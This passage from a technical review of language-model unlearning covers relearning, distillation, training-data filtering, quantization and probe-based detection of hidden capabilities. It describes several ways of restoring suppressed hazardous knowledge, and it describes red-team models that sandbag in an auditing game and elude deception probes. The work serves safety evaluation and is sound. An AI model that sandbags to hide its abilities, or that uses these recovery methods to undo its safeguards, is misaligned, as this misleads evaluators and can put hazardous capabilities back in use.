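Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, used such an untaught copy to study relearning in publicly available models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. They retrained each model on some of the forgotten authors and tested it on others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct text was less than half of the original model's before retraining and at least half afterward. They gave the untaught copy the same training and subtracted its revival rate from the unlearned model's. The difference, called "excess revival", is hard to explain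 as something the retraining taught.

Their results varied widely within a single method. In models where a separate internal measure indicated that gradient difference had changed the network deeply, relearning revived only 2.5% of the tested answers, compared with 80% where the change was shallow. For RMU, the figures were 0% and 69.5%. The relearning test can therefore distinguish between outcomes rather than reviving everything. Claims such as "RMU removes knowledge" or "RMU only hides it" are too general, because the outcome depends on how the developer applied the method. The low figures may slightly overstate how well the methods remove knowledge, since some removed fine-tuned birthdays much more easily than historical dates.

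Kaleem's experiment on birth cities also included an untaught model. Retraining on half of the forgotten people improved the models with hidden facts more than the untaught one, so the test detected facts that ordinary questions had missed. It also suggested that NPO and RMU had left traces of the facts behind. In the larger of the two models, the gain for a randomly chosen person was bigger after RMU than in the untaught model 82% of the time, and bigger after NPO 58% to 61% of the time. Linear probes had found almost no sign of the facts in the same models. However, the NPO result is only a little above 50% and comes from 48 people and a single untaught model, so it could partly be noise.

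An unlearned model can relearn more slowly than a model that was never taught the material. *UNO* (2025) reports this for image generators. After brief retraining, models that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits produced fewer images of that class than a model trained without it. With photographs of celebrities, however, every unlearned model recovered more than the untaught one. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

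Removal alone would not make a model slower to learn a subject than one that had never been trained on it, so something in the unlearned digit models must have been hindering the training. Some defences create such an obstacle deliberately, and they can make a relearning curve look flat while the knowledge is still there. A tester who stops after a fixed number of steps could wrongly conclude that the knowledge has been removed.

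To make a copy of a large commercial model that was never taught a dangerous subject, a developer would have to repeat the original training without that subject. This is usually too expensive, which is why developers turn to unlearning. A tester can instead use a different model that happens to know little about the subject, but it will also differ in other ways that affect how fast it learns.

### Repairing a damaged model

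Fine-tuning can also raise a score by repairing general damage to the model. A model that can no longer process a question properly or choose an option will fail a biology test regardless of how much biology knowledge it retains.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether performance collapses on everything or only on the forget set, and by whether brief retraining restores it. In their experiments with paper abstracts and computer code, a single round of unlearning mostly hurt performance on the forget set. For some methods, accuracy there fell well below the original 78.9%, and retraining brought it back to about 77%. Many rounds could ruin the model's performance on everything, in some cases permanently, though in others retraining restored nearly all of it.

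They also found that retraining could restore models that had collapsed but were still recoverable, while prompts, worked examples and compression could not. That makes retraining the most sensitive of these tests. However, the models recovered fastest when trained on the forget set itself, which could easily have taught them the material again. Training on unrelated text also restored some performance, though more slowly. This is better evidence that the knowledge had survived.

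Che and colleagues' results may partly reflect better guessing, because models can score about 50% on the WMDP biology questions from the answer options alone. If unlearning disrupted this ability, fine-tuning could have restored it without restoring any knowledge of biology. Better guessing might account for a good deal of the RMU model's rise from 0.26 to 0.57. The scores of 0.66 for representation rerouting and 0.71 for ELM are harder to explain this way, although guessing could account for part of those gains too. Testing the models on a subset of questions that can't be answered from the options alone would show more clearly how much knowledge fine-tuning restored.

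Testers can look for general damage by tracking other subjects alongside the forgotten one. If scores on harmless questions rise just as fast during retraining, much of the gain is probably repair. The result depends on which harmless questions they choose. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared a target subject with closely related material and general text. They found that in one model, RMU had changed the weights' sensitivity to the target by 7.05%, to related material that the model should have kept by 6.04%, and to general text by only 0.24%. A tester who checked only general text would have concluded that RMU had affected only the target, and could then have mistaken the repair of related knowledge for the return of the target.

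## Can a capability be removed so that little is left to recover?

A published relearning test would be of little use to an attacker if the developer had really removed the knowledge. Developers can try to do this by training a new model to copy only the old one's acceptable behaviour, by leaving hazardous text out of the training data, or by editing a finished model in a way that is hard to reverse.

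### Same behaviour, different weights

Most unlearning methods change a model until its outputs look right. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this would remove a capability even if the outputs were perfect. They used harmless abilities. They trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on English and Korean and then tried to remove its Korean. They trained another on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In each case they trained an "oracle", a model that had never seen the material to be forgotten. They then fine-tuned the original model until its outputs were almost indistinguishable from the oracle's.

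Both models were then trained on the forgotten material for 500 steps. The imitator relearned it much faster than the oracle, although the two had behaved alike beforehand. A second imitator, started from random weights, relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. Both imitators had copied the same behaviour from the same source, so the difference must have come from their starting weights, and some of the old ability had survived in the first imitator without showing in its outputs.

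### Starting from fresh weights

A developer who needs unlearning doesn't have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues tried copying an ordinary unlearned model instead. They trained a new model (the student), starting from random weights, to reproduce the output probabilities of the unlearned model (the teacher). This is called distillation, and AI companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. If the teacher's outputs on Korean text are useless, the student can't learn Korean from them, and it doesn't receive the teacher's weights, which still store the language.

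The students relearned the forgotten abilities much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the material. How slowly they relearned depended on the teacher's quality. The best arithmetic teacher solved 80% of the problems it was meant to keep and 1.3% of those it was meant to forget. A teacher made with RMU solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

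Training a whole new model is expensive. In a cheaper version called UNDO, the developer damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. If θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random noise, the damaged model has the weights

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of each original weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains some noise. If α and β are both 1, nothing is left of the old model. The procedure does enough damage to destroy abilities, unlike the light noise in a sandbagging test. The developer then restores only the wanted abilities. Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked, so the amount of damage seems to matter more than its form.

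More damage gives more resistance to relearning but takes longer to repair. Lee and colleagues measured resistance as

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is performance on the forgotten material after relearning, for UNDO, for unlearning alone and for a model retrained without the material. A value of 0 means that UNDO added nothing, and 1 means that it matched retraining. At its strongest setting it did match retraining, with 60% to 80% of the compute. Developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, because distillation can use unlabelled text.

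Korean and English are unusually easy to separate, though, and Korean made up half of that model's training data. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology and is a much smaller part of a normal model's training data. When Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on the WMDP questions with Gemma-2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model, its advantage shrank. UNDO still slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity in tests with seven kinds of attack. But it lowered the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability.

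They attribute this to insufficient repair, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but a longer repair would save less compute compared with retraining. UNDO is most attractive to a developer who was going to distil the model anyway, because unlearning the subject first then adds little compute.

### Never teaching the subject

A developer can also remove the hazardous text before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on all the text and others on text without the parts related to hazardous biology.

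The filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training data. The rest are flagged, and a small classifier can then check whether they are really about the hazardous subject. In the main phase of training, the team skipped this check and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. In the final phase, they compared filtering with and without the classifier, and using it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used for training.

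Lee and colleagues had called precise filtering of such large datasets impractical. *Deep Ignorance* used a deliberately crude filter, so its results do not quite contradict them. It shows that filtering is practical if a developer accepts losing about one document in twelve, many of them presumably harmless. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

Before any tampering, the filtered models did about as well as models with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, but they held up far better under fine-tuning. The team trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, which the paper describes as a more than tenfold improvement over the post-training safeguards.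 Training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

One kind of attack, which altered the models' activations, was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores. It failed when the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. The team suspects that the attack made the models better at guessing from the options. This is reasonable, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions.

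A more serious reservation is that the unfiltered models also knew little about the subject. To save compute, the team trained them only until they reached 50% on the full biology set, not far above the score from always picking the longest answer. Llama 4 Maverick scores 86.4%. (The main comparisons used stricter versions of the test.) A much larger model, trained on many times more text, might piece together the subject from passing mentions that the filter misses. The experiment can't rule that out, and repeating it at that scale would be very expensive.

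The team also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by teaching them to exploit patterns in the questions. It gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

Filtering training data can't help with a model that has already been trained. But the team released both the filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers who test relearning now have a comparison model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge, which such tests usually lack.

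### Choosing changes that are hard to reverse

Most developers would prefer to edit the model they have. In May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposed an explanation for why such edits are so easy to undo. It also introduced minor component unlearning (MCU), a method based on that explanation.

A model's activations vary in many directions as it reads text about the subject to be forgotten. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, ranks these directions by how much the activations vary along them. The first few, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation, while each of the rest, the minor components, accounts for very little. The researchers found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Relearning reverses much less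 of the change along the minor components.

They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 95% of the change along one component, so that the product in the exponent is about 3. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the product is 0.03 and the same attack reverses only about 3%.

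By this formula, an attacker with a hundred times as many steps would also reverse 95% of the change along the minor component. The researchers have a second argument for why that might not happen. Dominant components seem to carry features that many texts on a subject share, so training on some of those texts also restores features used in the others. Minor components carry details specific to single examples, and the corrections from different examples tend to cancel out. Both arguments treat the model as roughly linear near its starting weights, an approximation that becomes less accurate as the weights move further away.

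MCU removes the average activation and the dominant components from the quantity that unlearning tries to change, which pushes the changes into the minor components. The researchers tested MCU on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining the model on 80% of the forgotten questions and testing it on the other 20%. The table gives percentage accuracy after unlearning and after relearning.

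| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0 → 48.7 | 28.8 → 53.9 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MLP breaking is another unlearning method that changes activations. CIR, an earlier technique from a different team, removes the dominant components from each update to the weights. Adding MCU to RMU alone made little difference in biology and cybersecurity, and most of the knowledge still came back. The low scores in the last row depend on CIR, and MCU lowers them somewhat further. General ability fell slightly, from 65.1% on MMLU for the original model to between 63.8% and 64.7% for the models in the last row. Unlearning took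 longer with MCU, which needed 208 steps instead of 96 to reach about the same level of forgetting on the cybersecurity questions.

An ablation supports the explanation by showing that the choice of directions matters. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. MCU was not the best addition to CIR for cybersecurity. An older technique, which looks for weights whose close neighbours behave similarly, held cybersecurity accuracy to 28.5% after relearning, but it did worse than MCU on the other two subjects. MCU also worked less well on Qwen3-8B, where cybersecurity accuracy still rose from 29.0% to 36.4%.

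These tests were much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The hazardous datasets contained 144 biology questions and 203 cybersecurity questions, so the final scores come from about 29 and 41 questions. In biology, the improvement from adding MCU to CIR is about one question. The attacker made 100 passes over the training questions, but that is still very little material compared with 305 million tokens. The models had also unlearned a set of specific facts rather than a whole subject.

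The researchers also tried an attack they call strictly stronger, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Cybersecurity accuracy reached only 28.7%, compared with 31.6% from ordinary relearning, so this attack was apparently not stronger in practice.

The teams that developed MCU, UNDO and the filter also chose the attacks used to test them, so other teams need to check all these results. TAR is a reason for caution, because it resisted tampering but made the model's writing worse. The evidence for CIR is more independent. The MCU researchers used it as a baseline to beat, so they had little reason to make it look good, and it still prevented most of the recovery in biology.

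### Why compression can bring knowledge back

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights, which can erase the small changes that unlearning made to them. It requires no examples or knowledge of the forgotten subject, so a user could undo unlearning by accident.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how small the changes usually are. If unlearning may raise the model's error on other material by at most ε, and it changes n weights by equal amounts, the largest change it can make to each is roughly

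√( 2ε / (n · F) ),

where F measures how sensitive that error is to the weights on average. For a Llama model with about eight billion weights, they take ε as 0.02 and F as about 1, which gives a limit of about 0.0000022 per weight. In a common four-bit format, the narrowest gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00084, or some 380 times larger. Rounding would therefore erase most of the changes. Unlearning could make large enough changes within this limit only if it confined them to about 57,000 of the eight billion weights.

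The MANSU method first looks for the parts of the network that seem to produce the answers to be forgotten. It changes only those parts, about 3.2% of the weights, and leaves alone the weights that matter most for other abilities. After training, it enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding. The 3.2% is still thousands of times more weights than the formula seems to allow, yet the MMLU score fell by only three percentage points. The formula is evidently a rough guide rather than a hard limit.

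The clearest recovery in the paper's experiments involves an older method, a variant of NPO with extra protection for other abilities. On Qwen-3-8B, it lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 53.7% to 33.3% while leaving the general-knowledge score almost intact. Compression raised the accuracy to 44.3%, recovering more than half of the loss. The paper's headline example is less persuasive because the model was hardly usable even before compression. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, had reduced a Llama model's biology accuracy to 26.0% and its general-knowledge score to 23.5%, about what guessing would give. Compression then raised the biology accuracy to 31.0%.

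MANSU lowered the Llama model's biology accuracy from 76.3% to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further, to 39.0%. Sadhu and colleagues found no recovery in any of their eight main combinations of model and dataset. However, ordinary NPO did almost as well on the same model and subject, with accuracy of 44.3% before compression and 42.3% after, and a similar general-knowledge score.

The claim that enlarged changes always survive is also too strong, because MANSU bases the minimum change on the narrowest gap in the format, and other gaps are wider. The software also estimates the gap only to within a factor of ten.

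The scores also show that a lot of knowledge remained. The compressed Llama model was still 14 points above chance, more than a quarter of its original margin. On Qwen-3-8B, MANSU reduced biology accuracy only from 80.3% to 61.7%. Compression lowered it to 58.1%, which still left about 60% of the original margin above chance. The main MANSU experiments do not include a relearning test, so they provide little evidence about whether the removal would survive fine-tuning. The MCU researchers leave compression for future work.

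Compression is much less likely to restore a capability in a filtered model. If the model never learned the subject, there is no earlier version with that knowledge for rounding to bring back. The same should be true of a student model trained from random weights.

### Rebuilding an ability from what remains

Even perfect removal might not last. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which depend on combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A developer can list the facts to remove, but not every combination of harmless facts that could lead to the same capability. In one of their examples, a model that has unlearned certain computer attacks works them out again from basic programming concepts.

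The arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues is a harmless example. Multiplication is repeated addition, so a model that can add can in principle also multiply. Their unlearned model didn't, getting 1.3% of the forgotten problems right and 80% of the others, but it was small and trained only briefly. A model that can reason through many steps might multiply by repeated addition without any change to its weights, which would make a relearning test irrelevant.

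Barez and colleagues argue for this limit but do not test it. It probably matters more for skills such as programming than for isolated facts such as dates. Filtering has the same limit because it removes documents about a subject but keeps the general science and reasoning the model could use to work it out. More capable models should be better at working out what was removed, so a removal that holds for one model may not hold for its successor.

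Removing more knowledge would reduce the risk but also make the model less useful. Barez and colleagues point out that doing so could even make a model less safe in some respects. For instance, a model without knowledge of security flaws may be unable to recognise and avoid them.

A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the passages, so the two safeguards complement each other. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the passages.

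The passages were meant to make the questions easy enough for someone without training in biology to answer. Good results therefore show that the filtered models could understand the text, which takes much less skill than planning or carrying out anything dangerous. The team also notes that if a model can find a document with a search tool, a person could usually find it too, so the model may add little.

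For a closed model, this weakness could be useful. The developer could filter the hazardous material out of the training data, keep it in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. With an open-weight model, the developer can't control which documents a user gives the model.

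## Can suppression be detected without restoring the capability?

An evaluator who suspects a model has a hidden dangerous capability may not want to restore it just to find out. They can instead look for signs of suppression in the model's activations, in the pattern of its answers, or in how its predictions differ from those of an earlier version.

### Reading deception from activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The tester collects activations from texts with known labels, such as "honest" and "dishonest", and fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. For a new activation h, the probe's score is

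s = w·h + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high score means that h resembles the activations from the dishonest texts. The model itself stays exactly as it was.

In the first phase of the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the blue team could use probes but was not allowed to train the models. They told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added true or false statements after this instruction, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. They then applied the probe to the model's test answers and averaged the scores over each answer.

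Taylor and colleagues say this was arguably the team's best method in that phase. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, but its probe scores were high on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar had its password, even after they allowed for whether each answer was correct. It is still puzzling that Cedar's probe scores in tic-tac-toe tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered.

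Harmless habits also raised the probe scores, which jumped when Baobab and Oak used double negatives or repeated the answer options. The blue team could see which words were responsible but had no clean way to correct for them. The scores for Maple, an honest model, looked suspiciously high because the team compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. They no longer looked high when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The rules forbade the red team to train its models against probes, so the double negatives were only an educated guess about what would confuse the probes. A developer who could train against a known probe would probably be better at confusing it.

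The blue team checked their probes by telling a model to sandbag and seeing whether the probe's scores rose as the model's performance fell. Oak's scores didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored its probe, which left them without any evidence from inside the model. Even where the check succeeded, they were unsure whether the probe had detected deception or something that merely accompanied it in the training examples.

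Part of the difficulty is finding honest examples. They should resemble the test questions, or the probe may react to the change of subject. But the evaluator suspects the model of sandbagging on those questions, so can't safely label its answers to them as honest. After the game, the researchers tried to get round this by training probes on transcripts from the small reference model, which they had told either to sandbag or to answer normally. These probes scored Cedar higher than the reference model on the hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe, but not on the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, where Cedar was also sandbagging. They also failed to detect sandbagging in Oak.

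Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features and don't need labelled examples, had a similar problem. The strongest feature in the original Llama model concerned explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model wasn't refusing anything. So the fact that some of the strongest features in Cedar and Oak on the same tests concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal isn't clear evidence of suppression.

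A deception probe is little use on an unlearned model, which may have no internal sign of dishonesty even if it still stores the knowledge. The tester would instead train a probe to read the missing answer from the activations. If the probe succeeds on facts it was not trained on, some of the information must still be in the model. Failure is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, since probes missed most of the traces that retraining revealed in Kaleem's models.

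### Patterns in the answers

Many evaluators can't see a model's activations and have to work with its answers. One option is to look for scores below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) follows up a pilot that looked for such scores in small models told to underperform. In the pilot, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, but one model, Llama-3-8B, had started to favour certain answer letters.

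The follow-up used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Three models answered each question four times, once for each combination of instruction (answer honestly or sandbag) and option order (original or rotated by a random number of places). If a model was avoiding particular answers, its choices should move with the content, whereas a model that was just favouring a letter should keep choosing that letter.

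Cacioli measured how evenly the answers were spread with normalised entropy,

H = −(1 / log 10) · Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of answers that went to letter i. H is 1 when the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 when it always gives the same one. Under the sandbagging instruction, Llama's entropy dropped from 0.972 to 0.681 and its accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose E for 51.2% of the questions. After the rotation it still chose E for 49.9%, although the option labelled E was now a different one in every question. To turn the honest distribution of letters into the sandbagging one, about 48% of the answers would have to move to another letter. For the two sandbagging distributions, before and after rotation, the figure is 2.5%.

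Cacioli had registered a stricter test in advance, which required the model to give the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions. It did so on only 37.3%, an ambiguous result. The model tended to choose E, but the content still had some influence. It chose E 72.1% of the time when E was right and, by a rough calculation from its overall share of E answers, about 47% of the time when E was wrong. Its overall score, more than twice the 10% expected from guessing, also suggests that some of its knowledge was still affecting its choices.

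This check takes very little effort and needs only the letters a model chose. It could have helped with ten of the models that Tan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, which scored near chance but gave the same letter for every question. A model that knew nothing could behave that way too, so the pattern would be only a reason to investigate further.

The evidence for the method is thin because it comes from one small model and one explicit prompt. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction to sandbag, and their entropy hardly changed. Cacioli also notes that nobody knows the false-positive rate, because other kinds of pressure in a prompt might make an honest model favour a letter. A model that had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers in detail, as Cedar did, would probably imitate its spread of letters too.

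### The marks that unlearning leaves

Unlearning can also change how a model writes. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether an answer came from an original model or its unlearned version. Guessing would be right half the time. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, to four models, targeting the hazardous knowledge that WMDP covers. They trained the classifier on the models' answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, then tested it on answers to new questions from both sets and to everyday requests from UltraChat.

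The table gives the classifier's accuracy on single answers from the RMU models when given only their text. The last column gives each model's accuracy on MMLU before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP questions | MMLU questions | Everyday requests | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% | 50% | 58.5% → 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% | 63.4% → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% | 65% | 77.6% → 76.2% |
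| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% | 72.4% → 70.6% |

The classifier's high accuracy on WMDP questions is unsurprising, because RMU often makes a model's answers on the forgotten subject incoherent. High accuracy on unrelated questions is more surprising. Unlearning lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by less than two points, yet the classifier detected it from the model's MMLU answers 96% of the time. An evaluator could also combine many answers. If the classifier is right about 68% of single answers, and its errors are independent and equally common for the original and unlearned versions, a majority vote over 101 answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but combining answers can still improve accuracy.

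NPO was much easier to detect, with at least 98.9% accuracy on every model and every kind of question. It also did more damage, lowering Yi-34B's MMLU score from 72.4% to 41.5%, so the classifier may mostly have been detecting this damage. When the classifier used activations from the end of the network instead of text, its accuracy was at least 98% for both methods.

These figures depend on having the original model. Chen and colleagues trained each classifier on answers from both versions of the model they were testing, but an outside auditor will often have only one version. So they also tested activation-based classifiers on models that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. A classifier trained on Zephyr was about 99% accurate on Qwen and Yi and 75% on Llama. One trained on Llama did little better than guessing on the other three. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which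 of these cases applied.

A trace of unlearning shows that someone has tried to remove the subject, which makes it less likely that a low score means the model never learned it. But the trace doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded, because thorough and shallow unlearning both change a model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether models with stronger traces retain more knowledge. If the developer has already announced the unlearning, the check adds very little information.

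### Evidence from the developer

A developer has both versions of the model and can compare them directly. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that developers make this comparison when someone asks for their data to be deleted. They call the goal "auditability", meaning that the developer can show a measurable difference between the deleted data and the data it kept.

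They take a question and its correct answer, and ask how much less likely each token of the answer has become:

G = average over the answer's tokens of [ log p_original(token) − log p_unlearned(token) ].

If unlearning makes every token 100 times less likely, G is the natural log of 100, or about 4.6. The developer calculates G for many deleted and retained examples. Auditability is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted example has a larger G than a randomly chosen retained one. A value of 1 means G separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means G distinguishes them no better than chance.

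Some unlearning methods score poorly on this measure, so Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage called GapWiden. It pushes the gap on deleted data towards at least 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely, and holds the gap near zero on retained data. In tests on facts about invented authors, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the largest set of deletions, GapWiden raised average auditability across eleven methods from 0.944 to 0.997.

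With a wide gap, the model's odd behaviour on the deleted data may reveal to outsiders that someone requested a deletion. A second stage, GapVeil, hides this. The original model drafts each answer, and the system compares the probabilities the two models assign to it. If the gap is too large, the system discards the draft and tries again with its main words blocked. For example, the original model states that an invented author, Hina Ameen, teaches geology at the University of Karachi. With GapVeil, the system answers that she has no ties to any educational institution.

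This is useful for privacy, but the original model still has all the facts deleted from the unlearned model, and it writes every answer. The unlearned model only helps decide which drafts the user may see. Anyone who obtained the original weights would have the information, and Tiwary and colleagues warn that the engineered gap could help an intruder with access to either model's weights work out exactly what the developer had deleted. They consider the approach unsuitable for open-weight models without other safeguards.

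The guarantee is also narrower than the word "auditable" suggests. The developer calculates and reports the figure, and the user has to trust it without an outside audit. An independent auditor with access to both models could repeat the calculation, but a large gap would prove only that the unlearned model assigns a low probability to one wording of the answer, so a model that had only learned to avoid the answer would pass. A good score after GapWiden is even weaker evidence of anything else, because GapWiden trains directly on G. Tiwary and colleagues note that even retraining from scratch, which would remove the data, cannot prove the deletion to an outside observer.

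### Testing the method on something harmless

A developer can also apply a removal method to harmless knowledge, attack the result as hard as possible, and assume that hazardous knowledge would behave the same way. Much of the evidence on relearning comes from such stand-ins, including birthdays, facts about invented authors, and the Korean language. Researchers can publish every detail of these tests because a failed removal restores only harmless knowledge.

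How far the result carries over depends on how closely knowledge added by fine-tuning resembles knowledge from the original training. The added facts can be easier to remove, as the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment were. The extra fine-tuning can also damage the model's general abilities and make the results harder to interpret, which is why Chen and colleagues chose WMDP over other benchmarks.

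Stand-ins are often easier to separate from everything else, too. Tiwary and colleagues' two-stage procedure raised the average score for retained knowledge from 0.631 to 0.955 in tests on invented authors, but lowered it from 0.569 to 0.380 on news articles. They attribute the drop to overlap in names, phrasing and themes between the deleted and retained articles, which made the system reject answers it should have allowed. News is probably the better guide to hazardous biology, which has the same overlap problem. A developer who had tested only invented authors would have expected far less damage.

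A method's success in removing isolated facts doesn't reliably predict whether it will remove skills. One successful run also doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed, as the widely varying results of Song and colleagues showed.

A developer could reduce this last problem by removing a harmless subject and the hazardous one in the same run, then trying to restore only the harmless one. If it came back quickly, the hazardous subject might also be hidden rather than removed. But this test would work best when both subjects are hidden in the same way, and then retraining on the harmless one might restore both. Deeb and Roger's test relies on the same effect, in which retraining on some facts brings back others. The developer would therefore have to treat the retrained model as dangerous.

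### Less to leak, less to go on

One way to compare the evidence from all these checks is to ask how much more often a result would occur if the ability were present than if it were gone:

strength = P(result | ability present) / P(result | ability gone).

If a model correctly answers new questions after training that could not have taught it the answers, that is very strong evidence of suppression, because the result would be very unlikely if the knowledge had been removed. A trace of unlearning could be about as likely after removal as after suppression, since successful removal leaves traces too. The same goes for a large gap between the original and unlearned models. A high deception score is better evidence, but double negatives can produce one in a model that has nothing to hide, and nobody has measured how often honest models would score that high.

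In return, the tester doesn't have to create a more dangerous model. A probe score or a table of answer letters contains no hazardous knowledge, and publishing one doesn't give anyone a working model without its safeguard. But Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker choosing among many open-weight models could use traces of unlearning to decide which ones to attack. The researchers could also tell with more than 70% accuracy whether a prompt concerned the forgotten subject. That might help an attacker find out what the developer had tried to remove, although the attacker would still have to recover it.

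These checks may be most useful to evaluators for deciding which models need a stronger test. A suspicious probe score could justify fine-tuning a model on the developer's own servers, where the recovered version can stay. When a release decision depends on whether a model has a hidden capability, a clean score isn't enough reason to skip fine-tuning, because the probes missed Oak's sandbagging, which fine-tuning later undid.

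## Do published recovery methods help attackers more than checkers?

Evaluators and people who want to undo safeguards can read the same papers on noise injection, steering and relearning. Which group gains more depends largely on who has the model's weights and whether the developer can still fix a flaw after someone finds it.

### Weighing a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing research will prevent more misuse than it causes. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay used arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether those arguments hold for AI.

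What an attacker gains from a publication depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe don't give a formula, but a rough version of the idea is

attacker's gain ≈ (1 − chance of getting it anyway) × chance of being able to use it.

Suppose a novice would never discover a method alone and has a 5% chance of applying it after reading about it. Publication raises the novice's chance of using the method by 5 percentage points. An expert who could certainly apply it, but had a 95% chance of discovering it unaided, also gains 5 points. Someone in between, with a 30% chance of discovering it and a 60% chance of applying it once known, gains 42 points. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Where it falls depends on what researchers release, because attackers need less skill to use code than to apply an insight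 alone.

The same considerations apply to defenders, who also need a fix, people to work on it and a way to distribute it. Software makers can often meet these needs by writing a patch within weeks and sending it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, one building at a time.

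They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases. But many of their examples involve AI that imitates people, such as a chief executive's faked voice on the telephone, where the remedy would be to change social habits. A hidden capability is a weakness in the model itself. It resembles a software flaw if the developer controls every copy, or the master key if anyone can download the weights. The framework also leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a paper should be published.

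### Four levels of access

The table applies this to the three recovery methods.

| Access | What an outsider can run | Can the developer fix a flaw found later? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | None of the three | Yes, for all users |
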